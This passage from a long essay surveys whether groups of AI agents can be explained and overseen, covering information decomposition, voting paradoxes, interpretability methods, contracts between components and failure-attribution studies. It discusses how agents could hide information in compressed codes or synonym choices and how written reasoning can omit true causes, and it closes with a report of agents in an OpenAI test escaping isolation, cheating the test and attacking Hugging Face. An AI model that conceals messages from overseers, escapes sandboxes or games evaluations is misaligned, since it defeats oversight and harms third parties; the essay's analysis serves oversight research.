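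The lender's fault has this structure. The document reader can report income by the month or by the year, and the scorer can expect either. The score is right only if the two match. An engineer can fix the fault by replacing the monthly reader with an annual one, or the annual scorer with a monthly one. If two engineers each make one of these repairs on the same night, the fault comes back. Neither component can be singled out as the cause, because the fault comes from the mismatch between them.

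In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that researchers use this kind of information to decide when a group is more than the sum of its parts. They divide what two components reveal about an outcome into four amounts:

I(A, B; Y) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic.

Information is redundant if either component provides it alone, as when two agents have read the same page, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. In the two-coin example, the whole bit is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas would call a system's behaviour emergent only if the components carry some synergistic information about the outcome that matters.

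Researchers can measure I(A; Y), I(B; Y) and I(A, B; Y), but these three measurements can't determine the four unknown amounts, so researchers also have to choose a definition of redundancy. Several competing definitions exist, and some of the properties people want from a definition contradict one another. The number of amounts also grows so quickly that a full calculation becomes impractical with six or more components.

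A system with synergy can still be easy to explain. Exclusive-or is a simple rule: the output is 1 when the coins differ. Anyone who knows the rule and sees both coins can explain every result. Synergy rules out explaining the result by studying the coins one at a time. It also occurs within single systems. Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who found synergy between pairs of small processing units inside individual language models, mostly in the middle layers.

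### Verdicts that no member's reasons explain

A group can also reach a set of conclusions that none of its members holds. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made this problem well known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, he owes them only if he had a valid contract (P) and broke it (Q).

| | P: valid contract? | Q: broke it? | P and Q: owes damages? |
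|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the court as a whole holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he owes nothing. No judge believes all three. Judge 2 voted against damages because he believed there was no breach, and Judge 3 because he believed there was no contract, but a majority rejects each of those reasons. The court could instead vote only on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it, then deduce the verdict. The defendant would then have to pay, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't.

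If three judges answered both questions by tossing coins, the contradiction would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of the time. With more questions, it can become extreme. Suppose ten AI agents review a piece of software against ten safety requirements, and each agent finds one violation, each of a different requirement. Every requirement then passes by nine votes to one. If the coordinator approves software that passes every vote, it will approve this program, though all ten reviewers would have rejected it.

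An overseer could ask any of those agents why the program passed, get a faithful account of that agent's reasoning, and still learn nothing about why the program was approved. The table of votes and the rule for merging them explain the approval. Both are easy to read if someone has kept them, so this problem is much easier to solve than the one with the forest. But the merging rule has to be explained separately from the agents.

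### Explanations that don't join up

Zhu and colleagues make the fullest case that explaining the components of an agent system does not explain the system. They accept that existing methods work well on some components, particularly those that interpret images or text. But they argue that an investigator could have an explanation from every component and still not know why the whole system failed.

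One difficulty is that the parts' explanations come in different forms. For an image model, a common method highlights the areas of the picture that affected the result. For a language model, the explanation may be a set of numerical weights on words, and for a tool it may be a log of its actions. These explanations have no common unit, so an investigator can't compare a highlighted patch of an image with a line in a log to see which contributed more to a failure.

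Another reason is that most methods explain one step at a time, while an agent's mistake may do no damage until several steps later. Suppose a travel agent program reads "5/3" as the third of May when the customer meant the fifth of March. It searches for hotels in May, picks a good one and pays for it. Each later step is sensible given that date, so an explanation of the payment would correctly describe why the program chose the hotel but could miss the misread date. To find the error, an investigator would have to look back through the whole sequence of steps, which researchers call a trajectory. Zhu and colleagues add that a system serving many customers at once may produce thousands of component explanations, and an investigator must first find the ones that belong to the failed request.

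The paper contains no experiment and supports these claims only with a hypothetical failure and citations to other work. Its description of the methods is fair, and anyone can check that a highlighted image and an action log don't combine by themselves. But it also claims that some failures of the whole can't be reduced to the sum of the component explanations. That is true if "sum" means a set of separate explanations, but much less clear if the investigator also knows what each component passed to the next. In the travel example, the misread date and the record of its path through the later steps explain the failure completely. Zhu and colleagues recommend tracing causes from step to step, which requires such a record.

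*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, the Vector Institute in Toronto, tests part of the argument in a small experiment. It studies single agents that use tools, not groups of agents. One agent attempted 50 airline customer service tasks. A language model then read the log of each attempt and checked for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of a booking. It marked the agent as having lost track of a booking's state in 53% of failed attempts and 19% of successful ones.

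Chaduvula and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks and used Shapley values to explain its predictions. This let them rank the kinds of fault by average importance, but not locate the fault in a particular attempt. They conclude that explaining agents requires the logs.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison was one-sided. The Shapley values explained the simple model, not the agent, and the simple model had received only six yes-or-no marks per attempt, with no record of when each fault occurred. No method could have found the faulty step from those marks. The experiment also does not establish that the language model's diagnoses were right. The booking fault appeared in only 16 attempts, and the paper's figures are inconsistent, since the percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures but the paper elsewhere reports 28 and 22.

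### Measuring what a group adds

In an earlier paper, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to detect synergy directly in groups of language models by having ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

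To win reliably, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs. If ten agents always guess the same number, the total is always a multiple of ten, so they will never hit 503. If they all react to "too high" in the same way, the total tends to swing back and forth past the target.

Riedl ran 600 games with GPT-4.1, in three versions of 200 each. The agents received plain instructions, or instructions plus an invented personality, or a personality and advice to think about what the other agents might do. One of his measures compares the group with its members. Let V be the group's error, the total minus the target, and let Xₖ be the guess of agent k. Then the score is

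I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)].

A positive score means that the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess gives separately. A negative score is harder to interpret, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. If ten identical agents each give the same one bit, and the group gives that bit too, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. The measure can therefore miss synergy in a group whose members also have a lot in common.

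Only about 3.5% of the games individually passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the 5% that chance tends to produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the games. After a correction for bias, the typical score was above zero in all three versions, though the evidence was only modestly convincing in the version with advice about other agents. A separate measure of synergy in how two agents' current guesses predict their joint next guesses was also positive throughout.

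Another test measured how much information three agents together gave about the group's next error. With plain instructions or personalities alone, they gave practically none. With the advice to think about others, they clearly gave some, but no more than the best two of the three. Riedl concludes that coordination in that version came from pairs of agents aligned with the group's total. If so, someone studying those ten agents could learn most of what there was to know from the 45 pairs alone. However, the tests of particular agents only covered groups of up to three. The score for the whole group can detect synergy among any number of agents, but it doesn't show how many were involved, so some of the synergy may have come from larger subsets.

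The practical importance of the synergy is uncertain. The three versions won about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted winning, though groups with more of both did better. Riedl used one simple game and reduced every guess to "high" or "low" to make the calculations possible. The agents were also general language models with a narrow job, so the results provide little evidence about groups of narrow systems.

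Most importantly, the score measures prediction rather than explanation. A group can score high even when its strategy is easy to explain, as with the coins, and a group of identical agents will score low even if nobody understands any of them. A positive score is a useful warning that studying the members separately will miss something, but its size doesn't measure the explainability gap.

### When most interactions can be ignored

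A hundred components have about 10³⁰ subsets, but perhaps hardly any of them matter. The classic argument for this comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer. *The architecture of complexity* (1962) describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

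Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long period the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. Suppose there are ten rooms of ten cubicles each. An engineer who treats every cubicle separately has 4,950 pairs to consider. One who studies the inside of each room, and then the ten rooms as units, has 10 × 45 + 45 = 495 pairs. The number of subsets to consider falls from about 10³⁰ to 10 × 1,024 + 1,024, or about 11,000.

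He expected this pattern to be common because complex things form much faster from smaller units that are already stable. Companies also resemble the building, since people usually deal more with others in their own department than with people elsewhere.

Another of his examples shows how much an investigator gains from being able to check parts separately. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can set them one at a time and will need about 500. A combined AI system is like the clicking safe when engineers can check each component's work by itself. Such checks don't reveal the problem in the lender's system, because the reader's figure and the scorer's arithmetic both pass inspection.

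The million-step puzzle and the successful financial team come close to Simon's building, because their components worked almost separately. Riedl's guessers fit the long-run part of the idea, since the others affected each guesser only through the total. A debate in which every agent reads every answer in every round doesn't fit, because nothing separates the agents.

Near-decomposability fails when one thing connects or affects many parts of a system at once. Simon noticed such an exception in the economy, where most industries deal mainly with a few others but consumers are closely linked to nearly all of them. The blog post *Complex systems* (2011) adds trade unions and business lobby groups, which influence government without being part of it and are also active in other systems. In a group of AI agents, a shared memory could have the same effect. So could a shared language model, because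 its copies can make the same mistake without communicating.

The assumption also fails when a small signal has a large effect. Heat that leaks slowly through a wall changes the next room slowly, but a single word in a message can reverse a decision. The lender's reader passes only one number to the scorer, and that number alone can make the scorer rate a good applicant as a bad one. The philosopher Paul Cilliers makes a related objection in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper. He calls the assumption "a little optimistic" because the connections that cut across a system are nonlinear (their effects aren't proportional to their size) and therefore hard to predict.

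Whether engineers can ignore a weak link between components depends on how much the link can change the component that receives its output, not on how much information it carries. It also depends on how long the system runs. If each handover between agents has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error that matters later, a run with five handovers has about a 5% chance of containing such an error, so an investigator can usually ignore them. In a run with a hundred handovers, the chance rises to 63%.

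## Can understanding the components scale to understanding the whole?

Someone might be able to explain a hundred AI systems working together by knowing the limits of each system and recording what the systems pass to one another, without studying every possible group of them. In this form, the third claim doesn't require understanding the inside of a neural network.

### Opaque parts with known limits

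Drexler uses the term functional transparency for the idea that engineers can understand a system built from opaque parts. His argument begins with the information a component lacks. If a program that reads chest X-rays never receives patients' names, in training or in use, it can't include them in its reports. A system may infer more than its developers gave it, but only within limits. In Drexler's example, no system could work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. These limits also carry over from one component to the next. If a letter writer gets all its information about patients from the X-ray reader, it has no names either, whatever code the two use to communicate.

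He makes a similar argument about abilities. Developers want components to be fast and cheap, so a translation system is unlikely to keep the ability to steer cars. Engineers can also move an ability somewhere they can observe it. A system trained with access to a good calculator will tend not to develop its own arithmetic, so its calculations will appear in the records as calls to the calculator.

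Those records allow what Drexler calls a kind of "mind reading". A system that organises food production would normally call on cooking and delivery services. If it called on a service for making nerve poisons, an overseer would have reason to stop it, even without knowing how any of the services worked.

The argument about information has held up better than the one about abilities. Drexler expected abilities far from a component's task to be reliably absent, which is reasonable for a narrow X-ray reader. But an agent that extracts figures from company filings may contain a language model that can also answer chemistry questions. An engineer can restrict which documents and tools the agent can use and which other agents it can contact. But if the model can explain how to make a poison without calling a chemistry service, the records will show nothing unusual.

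Drexler also accepts that some arrangements of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He expects developers to notice and avoid such designs, and he thinks that would be easier than controlling a single self-modifying agent.

### Watching what agents do and plan

Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a market of agents. They suggest that overseers could regulate "a transparent, external system of interactions" instead of trying to align an opaque process inside one machine. Each agent would have a registered identity and role, and a tamper-proof log would record its transactions. An agent that runs code could contact an agent that holds data only through a monitored gateway. They think such a system might be easier to govern than a single AGI.

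But somebody has to build this market, and Tomašev and colleagues worry mainly about a patchwork AGI that emerges by accident in a network nobody planned. Such a network might have no common log and no gateways. Even a complete log can miss coordination. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by tracking each other's prices, without exchanging a message, so the log would contain every price but no agreement to fix them.

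Overseers may also have too much to read. If 1,000 agents each send one 100-word message a minute, they produce 144 million words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so reading everything would take 1,200 people. In practice, other AI systems would have to do most of the reading, and overseers would then need to know how far to trust those systems.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that some agents are readable on the inside too. These agents combine a language model with files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident's software records what the resident observes, selects the memories that matter and uses the language model to produce a plan.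 One resident, Sam Moore, starts the day with the goal of running in a local election and spends it trying to win his neighbours' votes, which anyone can explain by reading his goal and his plan.

People explain each other's behavior in the same way, by beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the language model that turns goals into plans has many uninterpretable elements. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) had already drawn this distinction, predicting that people would find explanations in natural language easier to follow. But it said interpretability was "likely as hard" for agents that communicate in language as for other agents.

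A stored plan is better evidence than an explanation that an agent gives afterwards, because the software feeds the plan back to the model to guide its actions, so editing the plan can change what the agent does. Anyone reading the plan also needs to know how the software uses it. If the software reversed the meaning of each sentence before acting on it, "buy no shares" would be an order to buy. An engineer can check this by reading the software, which is ordinary code.

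This argument applies only to components built on broad language models, since a system that reads X-rays has no written goals. Drexler's limits on ability are more useful for narrow components.

### Looking inside one component

Researchers can also study the network itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods for doing so and describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. This is close to the explainability gap defined earlier.

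A network's internal state at any moment consists of long lists of numbers called activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it may be high for several unrelated subjects. This may be because the network stores more concepts than it has activations, by giving each concept a pattern spread over many of them. With only two activations, for instance, "dog" could be (1, 0), "car" (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is the same for "car" and "tax", but each concept has a different pair. This idea, called superposition, is still a hypothesis for large language models.

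A sparse autoencoder searches for such patterns. It is an extra network that converts the activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

averaged over a large body of text. D(z) is the rebuilt version of h, so the first term measures the rebuilding error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets how heavily they count. In the example, z would have three entries, and a passage about cars would give (0, 1, 0). Researchers then look at the passages that make an entry large and name it after what they have in common. Barez and colleagues report that such methods have recovered millions of these features, and that some of them affect what a model does.

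The penalty that makes z readable also distorts it. The penalty grows with the size of each entry, so a concept that is clearly present may register only weakly. It is also smaller when one entry is active instead of two, so a passage about poodles may activate a "poodle" entry and leave the "dog" entry at zero, a fault called feature absorption. For the same reason, an overseer who watched only a "fraud" entry might miss a case of insurance fraud. One newer version of the method corrects the weak readings by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries and setting the rest to zero, but no version is best for every purpose.

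Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Suppose a small language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary". A researcher runs the model again on a sentence with different names, copies one part's output from that run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, researchers traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads, which are parts that move information between words. They grouped the heads by the job each seemed to do.

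This work takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the circuits that people had found for six tasks. The agent designed its own experiments to work out what each part did, using about 14 tool calls per part. Its descriptions often matched the published ones, but the same model did about as well when it worked from a fixed set of results in a single pass.

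Some of the published descriptions were doubtful. According to one, a certain head attends to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, that word received the most attention only 42% of the time. Claude also seemed to have memorised the published findings for at least one task, so a match didn't always mean it had worked out the answer.

Automation gave better results for individual features. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had agents propose competing descriptions of a feature and test them with new prompts. The resulting descriptions were better than labels generated in a single pass, mainly in models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

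It is unclear how much these methods add to reading what a model writes. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI investigators predicted how a model would behave if its circumstances were different. Investigators with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those who had only its transcripts. This is a bad sign for the current tools but mildly encouraging for anyone who plans to rely on reading the messages between components.

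### A thousand agents and three models

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on three language models. All copies of a model have the same weights, so an analysis of its features and circuits applies to every copy. If each analysis takes a team one year, the company needs three years of work instead of a thousand. The agents form 499,500 pairs, but there are only six pairings of models, including each model with itself.

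This saving is the best reason to think that understanding components could scale, but it is incomplete because copies differ in their instructions, tools and memories. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called Agents of Chaos, in which six agents kept their identities, memories and routines in text files. The underlying models stayed the same, and the agents adapted mainly through changes to these files as they ran. Explaining any one agent would require its current files, which are in readable plain text, as well as an analysis of its model.

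Applying an analysis also takes more computation as the number of agents grows. A company can build a sparse autoencoder once per model, but to monitor 1,000 agents with it, the company must run it on the activations of all 1,000 as they work. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for studying the internal mechanisms of models in groups, but acknowledges that doing this for large populations still takes a lot of computation.

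Each additional type of model may need its own analysis. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that separately trained models often develop similar methods, but only fragile evidence that they represent things internally in the same way. Analyzing a patchwork AGI made of thousands of different specialists would therefore take far more work than analyzing one made of a thousand copies of three models, unless the specialists were as simple as decision trees.

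If a company runs 1,000 agents on only three models because fewer models are easier to understand, many of the agents will share the same blind spots. Voting ensembles that use few models have the same disadvantage.

### Composition by contract

Software engineers often give each part of a system a contract, which is a promise that if the input meets one condition, the output will meet another. This lets them combine parts they haven't inspected. In the lender's system from the first section, the contracts might be as follows.

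| Component | If it receives | It guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | A legible payslip | The applicant's annual income in pounds |
| Scorer | An annual income in pounds | A score that reflects the risk of default |
| Letter writer | A score that reflects the risk of default | A letter with the right decision |

An engineer then checks that each guarantee satisfies the next component's condition. If the reader's guarantee specified a monthly income, the engineer would see the mismatch with the scorer in the table before the lender refused anyone. A chain of 100 components needs only 99 such checks, none of which requires looking inside a component.

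If the guarantees fit together and every component keeps its contract, the final output must be acceptable. Real components sometimes fail, so let εᵢ be the share of runs in which component i receives an acceptable input but produces an unacceptable output. If a run ends badly, some component must have been the first to break its contract, and its own input was acceptable. The chance of a bad result is therefore at most the sum of the individual chances:

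P(bad result) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

Five components that each fail 1% of the time give at most a 5% chance of a bad result. For 100 such components, the upper bound is 100%, which is uninformative. Unlike the jury theorem, the bound holds even when the failures are related.

Each component must therefore be more reliable as the number of components grows. For the bound to stay at 5%, each of 100 components can fail in at most 1 run in 2,000, and each of a million components in at most 1 run in 20 million. Voting on each step, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, is one way to reach this reliability if the errors are independent enough.

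A failure rate from one setting may not apply in another. Suppose a scorer fails on 1% of all applicants, and nearly all of those failures involve self-employed people. If a coordinator sends it only self-employed applicants, it will fail much more often. For a similar reason, boosting needed weak rules that worked on every weighting of the examples. An engineer has to measure εᵢ on the inputs that the rest of the system sends, and those inputs can change whenever somebody replaces another component.

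Loops cause a different problem. Suppose two agents check each other's figures, and each guarantees that its figure is right if the other's is right. They could agree on a wrong figure without either breaking its guarantee. A chain avoids this problem because its first input comes from outside, so at least one condition doesn't depend on the other components.

The most useful contracts are the hardest to enforce. An ordinary program can check that a score is between 0 and 1,000, but that is a weak guarantee. A guarantee that a summary fairly represents the evidence is much more useful, but only something that understands the evidence can check it. Contracts therefore suit narrow components with definite outputs better than agents that write reports. They must also cover the rule for combining results, since the ten software reviewers in the previous section could each have kept a promise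 to report honestly and the program they reviewed would still have passed.

A contract can show that a result is acceptable without explaining why the system chose it, so an applicant who asks about a low score still needs an explanation of the scorer. But when something goes wrong, an investigator can use a record of which condition failed first to identify the component to examine.

### Six ways to study a group of agents

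Najarro and colleagues want to use groups of language-model agents to study how lifelike behaviour arises. They argue that these groups are unusual in being both complex and open to inspection, because the agents communicate in plain language. A language agent is far too complicated to be understood through a short rule, as a cell in a simple simulation can be, but an investigator can question it. The paper lists six kinds of evidence, which it calls channels.

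| Channel | What an investigator examines |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | How an agent's outputs vary with its inputs |
| Attributional | Which inputs or internal parts caused a particular output |
| Concept-based | Features in the activations, such as those from a sparse autoencoder |
| Mechanistic | The circuits that carry out a computation |
| Agentic | The agent's written reasoning and its answers to questions |
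| Stigmergic | Traces that agents leave in their shared environment, such as files and tool calls |

Only the stigmergic channel is specific to groups, and it can be informative without access to the models' internals. In Smallville, researchers used the residents' memory records to trace how information spread through the town. In another simulation, TerraLingua, agents with limited lifespans leave behind objects that later agents use, and an observer called the AI Anthropologist reconstructs the society's history from its logs and objects. Because the observer is also an AI agent, somebody would have to check its account against the logs.

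The other five channels explain the components. They would be enough to explain the whole only if an investigator could combine their results, and Zhu and colleagues doubt that this is possible when the explanations come in different forms. *Conversable Complexity* sets out a perspective and reviews other people's systems. It contains no experiment that compares an explanation reached through the six channels with a known cause.

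Najarro and colleagues warn that agents' statements about themselves can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend comparing several channels. That is sensible, but agreement between channels is stronger evidence when they can't share a fault. An agent's written reasoning and its later answers come from the same model, so both could omit the same thing. A tool log written by separate software is a better check on either.

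### Messages that mislead or can't be read

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its answer. The prompts contained hints such as "I think the answer is (B)". The models sometimes followed a hint to a wrong answer and gave plausible reasons without mentioning the hint.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are not very worried, because developers wouldn't put such hints in an agent's prompts and GPT-4 didn't make the same errors when the two of them tried similar hints. Neither reply works well for a group of agents. Each agent's prompt includes messages from the others, and "I think the answer is B" is a normal message in a debate. Najarro and colleagues also cite studies from 2025 in which models' written reasoning was still unreliable.

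Newer evidence on whether models can report on their own internal states is mixed. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and the model sometimes detected it. In another study, models were no better at identifying the setting that controlled the randomness of their own outputs than that of other models' outputs.

A message between agents can be useful evidence even if it isn't a truthful account of the sender's reasons, because it shows what the next agent received. If one agent writes "the supplier has gone bankrupt" and another then cancels an order, an investigator can see what the second agent had been told, even if the first agent made the bankruptcy up. The investigator would still need to explain why the first agent did so.

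Messages can also become so compressed that people can't read them without a codebook. Suppose agents often need to send one of 1,024 standard requests, all equally common. An English sentence might take fifty characters, but ten binary digits are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In the shortest possible code, every string of ten digits is a valid message, so the traffic has no patterns and looks like random noise. Someone with the codebook could read it as easily as English. Engineers have the codebook if they designed the code, but perhaps nobody has it if the agents developed the code in training.

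Limiting the length of messages could therefore help or hurt. It forces agents to leave out unimportant details, but it also encourages this kind of compression. It does at least cap how much they can hide, since a ten-bit message can't distinguish more than 1,024 possibilities, whatever the code. Drexler's point about missing information also holds for messages that nobody can decode.

Even messages in plain English can hide information. If an agent can choose between two synonyms at 20 places in a message, its choices can encode any of 2²⁰ (about a million) hidden messages while the text reads normally. Rewording every message with a separate program would disrupt such a code but might change the meaning.

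The hardest system to understand is one whose components exchange activations instead of text. Developers might prefer this because a model loses information when it puts its internal state into words. A choice among 50,000 words carries at most about 16 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits, though a real vector would carry much less useful information.

Engineers could study such a vector with the methods they use inside a single model. Drexler suggests training another network to extract a particular kind of information from it. If that network can identify the objects in a picture from the vector alone, the vector contains information about the picture. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing, especially if the sender is hiding something. Drexler excludes that case by assuming that the representation isn't "adversarially opaque".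 Even if the network succeeds, the receiving component may not use the information. An interface that passes such vectors is about as hard to understand as the network that produces them.

### One model or many?

A combined system can offer a few places where all the information has to pass through something readable. It doesn't necessarily offer more places to observe than a single model of equal ability. Engineers can already record every activation in a single model, which is far more than anyone can interpret.

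Suppose agent A reads a hundred documents and sends agent B a one-paragraph summary. If B has no other source of information about the documents, they can affect what it does only through that paragraph. Now suppose a single model reads the documents, writes the same paragraph as part of its reasoning and then answers. The model still has access to the documents when it answers, so its answer may depend on a detail that the paragraph leaves out. The paragraph therefore contains everything the final step could use from the documents in the two-agent system, but not in the single model.

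The paragraph usually leaves out something useful, so the narrow interface that helps an overseer may make the system perform worse. Developers therefore have a reason to share all the documents or replace the text with vectors. If Ngo is right in predicting that arrangements which emerge in training will outperform designed ones, developers would have another reason to abandon the narrow interface. A combined system that started out easier to explain than a single model might lose that advantage as its developers improved it.

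A mixture of experts has components but lacks readable interfaces. Engineers can see which experts the router selects. If it picks two out of 64 for each fragment of text, there are 2,016 possible choices, so each choice gives engineers at most 11 bits of information. From a log of these choices, they might learn that certain experts are active on legal text, but not what those experts do with it. So although the model is built from components, overseeing it is much like overseeing any other single network.

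If researchers could divide a single network into circuits with known functions and few connections between them, they could explain it much as they would a nearly decomposable group of agents. Barez and colleagues describe ways to encourage this structure during training, such as limiting how many connections or neurons can take part in a computation. But researchers have to discover the boundaries of a circuit, and information may bypass them through routes nobody has found. Engineers can set the boundaries between separate agents themselves and block other routes.

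## How well can people trace what a group of AI agents did, and why?

Logs and readable messages help only if someone can use them to work out why a system failed. When the travel program described earlier books a hotel for the wrong month, an investigator can ask what happened (it paid for a room in May), which action caused the mistake (it misread "5/3") and why it acted that way (perhaps most dates in its training data put the month first). A complete log is enough to establish what happened. To identify the cause, the investigator must also judge what would have happened if the program had acted differently. Explaining why it acted as it did requires evidence about the program itself.

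Researchers have tested how well people and language models can name the cause. In July 2026, a serious incident at OpenAI gave investigators reason to attempt all three tasks on a group of more than a thousand agents. The agents in both the tests and the incident contained general language models, so neither provides direct evidence about groups of narrow systems.

### Finding the decisive error

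In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs of 184 failures from 127 teams of agents trying to answer practical questions. A program assembled 126 of the teams, each for a particular question. Engineers designed the other team, Magentic-One, by hand. It has five agents, with separate ones for tasks such as browsing the web and reading files.

They call an error decisive if correcting it would have rescued the run. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Agent i's action at step t is a decisive error if

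Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that action corrected) = 0,

where the later actions change to fit the correction. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs. If an agent had searched the web and failed to find a fact, they had to visit the same pages to see whether the fact was there. The work took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they sometimes disagreed about these until they discussed them. The test's correct answers are therefore the experts' agreed opinions about what would have made each run succeed.

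Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to look for the same errors using three methods. A model could read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table gives average results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with equal weight on the hand-built team and the others.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
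|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Half by half | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The best method for finding the right agent succeeded slightly more than half the time. The best method for finding the right step beat a random choice by less than three percentage points. On the hand-built team's logs, which ran up to 130 steps, the best method found the right step 8.8% of the time, and every method scored close to zero on the longest logs.

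False alarms may partly explain the decline for the method that reads one step at a time. If a model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has about an 8% chance (0.95⁴⁹) of getting past 49 sound steps to reach an error at step 50, and less than a 1% chance of reaching an error at step 100.

Accuracy rose when the model had the right answer to the team's original question and when it had to give reasons. Combining two methods, so that the model first picked an agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps, raised accuracy on the hand-built team's steps from about 8% to 12% but used 70% more tokens. Stronger reasoning models gave mixed results. OpenAI's o1 found more of the right steps than GPT-4o but was worse at naming the agent from the whole log.

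The methods were more useful for finding patterns. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in Magentic-One. That would help an engineer decide what to improve first, but not a customer who wanted to know why a particular request had failed.

These results probably understate what current models can do, since developers have replaced every model in the test. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) cites about ten later papers on the problem, including two benchmarks from 2026 and methods that turn a flat log into a graph of causes. But *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) suggests that the problem remains hard. In that study, language models read entire debates between agents and tried to classify what had gone wrong. They sometimes recognised a broad category, such as a failure to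 reach agreement, but struggled to tie a failure to a particular turn or to tell whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

*MAESTRO* (2026) adds that teams of agents often fail a task without any error message, so an investigator may not know where to start or even that anything went wrong. When several language models judged the cause of the same failures, they disagreed about the details. That disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges saw only the team's final response and the correct answer, which aren't enough to identify the cause reliably.

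### When no single agent is at fault

A test that requires investigators to name one agent and one step assumes that every failure can be traced to a single agent's error. In the lender's case, correcting either of two systems would have fixed the mix-up between monthly and annual income. Under the rule of taking the earliest error, the right answer is the document reader, but only because it acted first. An investigator could give that answer and still mislead people about what needed fixing. The assumption also fails for the ten software reviewers, because the fault lay in the rule for merging their votes.

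The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) classifies failures by kind but doesn't identify which agent was at fault. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 logs from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, in three groups.

- System design issues concern the task and the roles that the agents received.
- Inter-agent misalignment concerns what agents passed to each other, or failed to pass.
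- Task verification concerns the checks on the finished work.

People can apply these labels consistently. When three annotators independently labelled 15 logs, their Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a language model labelled the full collection, and the annotators' agreement with each other doesn't show that the model's labels are correct.

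The groups also don't separate faults in single components from faults in coordination. When Anthropic's lead agent gave its subagents a vague topic, two of them investigated the same thing. An annotator could reasonably classify that as either a badly specified task or a breakdown between agents. So even an exact count of the failures in each group wouldn't show how many an engineer could have found by examining the agents one at a time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that examining them individually can never be enough, because parts that all work as designed can still cause an accident together, as the lender's did.

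### A thousand agents at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other. Some found they could leave notes for each other in a shared store of software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. Agents used it to work on ways to cheat the test, and between 11 and 13 July many of them attacked the company Hugging Face.

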